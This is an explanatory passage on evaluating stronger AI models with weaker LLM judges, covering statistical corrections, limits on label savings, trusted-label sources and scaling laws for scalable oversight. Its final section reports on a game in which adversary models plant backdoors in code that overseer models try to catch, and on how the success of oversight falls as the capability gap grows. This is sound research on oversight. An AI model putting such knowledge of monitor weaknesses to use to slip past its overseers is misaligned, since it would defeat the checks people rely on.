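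None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' replies, met the condition. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On an easier benchmark, AlpacaEval, the much smaller GPT-4.1 mini met it.

In simulations with a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7 and 200 labels, the corrected intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. Intervals based on the raw pass rate almost never did, except at a few values of the true accuracy. Lee, Zeng and colleagues also give an example in which about 200 labels produce an interval less than 10 points wide, but the example is favourable because the corrected accuracy is zero and they cut the interval off at zero.

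### The most that a judge can save

A better method uses the labels and the verdicts together. Prediction-powered inference starts from the share of correct answers in the labelled sample and adjusts it by comparing two pass rates:

estimate = share correct in sample + λ × (pass rate on all answers − pass rate on sample)

If the judge passes 84% of the sample but only 80% of all the answers, the sample was probably a little easier than the rest, so the method lowers the estimate. The weight λ depends on how informative the judge is and is zero for a useless one, so with a well-chosen λ the method is never worse than using the labels alone. In the worked example, it reduces the margin from 6 points to about 5.

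Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that no unbiased method can do better than this one. With unlimited verdicts, it needs 1 − ρ² times as many labels as the developer would need without the judge, where ρ is the correlation between verdict and truth. For yes-or-no verdicts, ρ is the Matthews coefficient, so a judge with a coefficient of 0.5 reduces the number of labels needed by 25%.

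The main theorem limits ρ² to at most 0.5 for a weak judge, one whose verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the model's answers are. Such a judge can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by at most half, however many verdicts it gives.

To see where the limit comes from, suppose a model gives 900 correct answers out of 1,000, and the judge also makes 100 mistakes. The most useful judge with that many mistakes fails all 100 wrong answers and 100 correct ones. Every answer it passes is correct, but the 200 it fails are half correct and half wrong, so the variance among them is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Without the judge, the variance of a label is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. With the judge, only the failed answers contribute variance, which leaves 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. That is 56% of the original, so the judge reduces the number of labels needed by 44%.

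The general proof replaces each verdict with the probability *r* that an answer with that verdict is correct (here, 1 for a pass and 0.5 for a fail). If S is the average probability that this forecast gives to the truth, and b is the model's accuracy, then

ρ² ≤ 1 − (1 − S) / [2b(1 − b)]

Dorner and colleagues show that S cannot exceed b when the judge is no more accurate than the model. Setting S to its maximum, b, gives ρ² ≤ 1 − 1/(2b). The judge can therefore save at most 29% of the labels when the model is right 70% of the time, and 44% when it is right 90% of the time. This limit approaches half only as the model's accuracy approaches 100%.

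The theorem assumes that the method is unbiased and that the developer labels a random sample of the model's answers. In the example, a developer who already knew that every passed answer was correct could label only the failed ones, and would need about a ninth as many labels. The theorem also concerns how often the judge's verdicts are right, not how often it could answer the questions itself. If checking is easier than answering, the theorem may not apply to a less capable judge. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, for example, the limit rises from twice the effective number of labels to four times.

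Elasky and colleagues' larger Qwen pair is such a case, and it shows that even a judge the theorem doesn't cover may save few labels. The model's programs were right about 74% of the time, while the judge's verdicts were right 78% of the time when it saw only the answer and 88% after a debate. The published error rates give a Matthews coefficient of about 0.36 without the debate and 0.67 with it, so the judge would save about 13% and 45% of the labels, respectively.

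Dorner and colleagues found the same in practice. On MMLU, judges more than doubled the effective number of labels only when the best models of the time judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 nearly doubled it for some models but never fully did. Using the judge's confidence instead of a yes-or-no verdict helped somewhat, but not enough to double it for frontier models.

A high rate of agreement with the truth doesn't guarantee that a judge is useful for estimating a model's accuracy. If 95% of the model's answers are correct and the judge passes a random 95% of them, the judge agrees with the truth 90.5% of the time and its pass rate equals the model's accuracy. But its verdicts carry no information about which answers are correct, so using it doesn't reduce the number of labels needed.

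### Using bounds on the error rates

The theorem does not apply to a method that accepts a little bias. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) look for the model failure rate and judge error rates that together make all the observed labels and verdicts most likely. They keep the judge's error rates within set bounds, which stops a small sample from producing wild estimates.

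The bounds could come from outside knowledge of the judge, but in the experiments they come from the labels, so the method still needs a labelled set. For example, if a judge catches 12 of 20 failures in the labelled set, the method bounds its true catch rate with a 75% credible interval, roughly 0.47 to 0.71. The interval narrows with more labels.

In one test, Llama 3.1 8B judged a small Qwen model's classifications of toxic comments. In another, Llama 3.3 70B judged whether Alpaca 7B's replies were unsafe. The bounds reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the unbiased methods, roughly the same improvement as adding 10% more labels. When the researchers also grouped answers by the judge's confidence and estimated error rates separately for each group, the reductions reached about 23% in the first test and 30% in the second. The gains were largest when labels were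 scarce.

Both judges were at least ten times larger than the models they judged, so these tests don't show how the method works for a weak judge. Shen and colleagues also analysed the simplest version of the method, which replaces the bounds on each error rate with a single value. They proved that if the value is wrong, the estimate stays biased however much data the developer collects. When failures are rare, the rate of false alarms on good answers matters most. At a failure rate of 5%, an error in that rate causes 19 times as much bias as an equal error in the catch rate. The analysis doesn't cover the version used in the tests, which takes its bounds from the same labels that it then analyses.

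### Why the rates may not hold for a stronger model

Lee, Zeng and colleagues point out that their correction still works when the share of correct answers changes, so a developer could measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for later models. But reusing them assumes that the judge's verdict depends only on whether an answer is correct, not on what kind of correct or wrong answer it is.

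A stronger model's mistakes may be harder for a judge to catch. Suppose a judge rejects 90% of careless mistakes and 20% of subtle ones. If three-quarters of a weak model's mistakes are careless, the judge's specificity on that model's answers is 0.725. If only a quarter of a stronger model's mistakes are careless, the specificity falls to 0.375. When the stronger model is right 90% of the time and the judge's sensitivity is 0.95, the judge passes 91.75% of its answers. Correcting that figure with the weak model's specificity gives an estimated accuracy of about 95%, so the stronger model's error rate appears to be 5% instead of 10%. Training a model on the judge's verdicts can also shift its mistakes toward subtle ones.

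The judge's sensitivity can fall too. Dorner and colleagues consider a judge that answers yes-or-no questions and passes any answer that matches its own. Suppose the judge is right on 70% of the questions, and two better models, with 80% and 95% accuracy, are also right on all of those. The 80% model matches the judge on the 70% that both get right and the 20% that both get wrong, so it scores 90%. The 95% model shares only 5% of wrong answers with the judge, so it scores 75%. The judge ranks the better model lower because that model is more often right where the judge is wrong.

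*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a large effect of this kind in real data. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, the denominator of the correction was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's.

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
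| Raw pass rates | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made the error worse and put the wrong model ahead with apparent confidence. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful. Prediction-powered inference put the right model ahead but overstated its lead. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, produced the same pattern.

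Fiedler recommends estimating the denominator for each model and checking whether the difference between them could be zero. In biology, this check gave a clear warning. In mathematics, where the two models were almost equally accurate, the check found no clear difference, but the shared correction still wrongly put Qwen ahead with both judges. Passing the check therefore doesn't justify reusing the rates. These results cover only one pair of models, and results in other subjects were mixed. The check also requires trusted labels for the stronger model's answers, which are the hardest to get.

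### Where trusted labels can come from

When claims are too hard for an expert to check readily, developers can insert errors on purpose, so that the labels don't depend on an expert spotting them. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presents five datasets of long solutions in which experts have confirmed that the reasoning is correct or marked its errors.

| Dataset | Subject | Items experts marked as reliable |
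|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | medicine | 222 |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | science | 382 |
| Modified TheoremQA | mathematics and science theorems | 190 |
| Python650 | arguments about whether programs are correct | 1,266 |
| CELS | law, surgery and the artificial language Lojban | 372, with 4,022 sentences marked individually |

Models made some of the errors while answering questions chosen to be hard for them. In other cases, researchers prompted models to introduce a flaw, or experts wrote the flawed solution themselves. Someone who plants an error knows where it is, even if a colleague of equal skill would miss it.

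Researchers can also use the annotations to test whether a judge rejects an answer for the right reason. One part of Python650 contains only arguments that reach the right verdict on a program but misidentify its fault. Ordinary specificity counts a rejection as correct whatever the reason, so it can overstate what a judge understands. But Recchia and colleagues used a Claude model to compare the judges' explanations with the experts', and that model also makes errors.

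Planted errors may differ from those a stronger model makes unprompted, so a judge's error rate on planted errors may not apply to the unprompted ones either. The datasets also include only questions that some expert can answer.

Programs can provide labels beyond that point. Hidden tests can show that code fails, and a proof checker can confirm every step of a proof that no person has followed. Such labels are plentiful, but they are only as reliable as the tests, as Elasky and colleagues found with BigCodeBench. They also cover the tasks where a developer least needs a judge, and a judge's error rate on code is weak evidence of its error rate on policy reports.

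Labels can also come from questions that have only recently been settled, such as forecasts whose outcomes are now known or questions that specialists used to disagree about. A developer can ask the stronger model for claims about these questions and score the judge's verdicts against the answers. This works only if neither model learned the answers in training, so each newer judge needs more recently settled questions.

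### Extrapolating to larger gaps

If error rates change with the model, a developer might try to predict the change from a trend. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had models of different strengths play four games as both overseer and adversary. They gave each model an Elo rating in each role, so that the overseer's chance of success is

1 / [1 + 10^((adversary's rating − overseer's rating) / 400)]

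They then fitted lines relating these ratings to the models' general ratings on Chatbot Arena. A 400-point gap there means voters would prefer the stronger model's reply about 91% of the time.

In debate, the overseer is the judge and the adversaries are the debaters. On TruthfulQA questions, stronger judges did better, and stronger debaters were no harder to judge. On BoolQ, the ratings of both judges and debaters mostly stayed flat as the models got stronger.

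Debate's estimated success rate at a gap of 400 points is 51.7%, barely above the 50% a judge would get by picking a side at random. The other games' rates are much lower, but a random player almost never wins those games. If a judge were right 51.7% of the time about both correct and wrong claims, the denominator in the correction formula would be 0.034, so the formula would multiply any error in the judge's pass rate by about 29.

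The estimates also assume the best possible chain of intermediate overseers, in which each system supervises a slightly stronger one and the whole chain fails if any step fails. They assume the steps are independent, although in practice a mistake at one step could carry over to the next.

The 400-point figures come from extending the fitted lines beyond the observed data. The researchers' online summary, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, lists models with ratings from 1103 to 1377, so the widest gap they could observe was 274 points. The summary's statement that success falls quickly to zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points is also an extrapolation.

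Extending a straight line is risky because skill at a game can level off. Engels and colleagues saw this in a simple counting game, where models below a certain strength could not play and all models above a higher threshold played perfectly. They assume that skill does not level off in their estimates for the four oversight games.

In the game about backdoors in code, stronger adversaries won more often because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those of weaker models. Once nearly every backdoor works, adversaries will no longer be able to improve this way, so the trend in their win rate is not a reliable guide to whether overseers will fall further behind after that.
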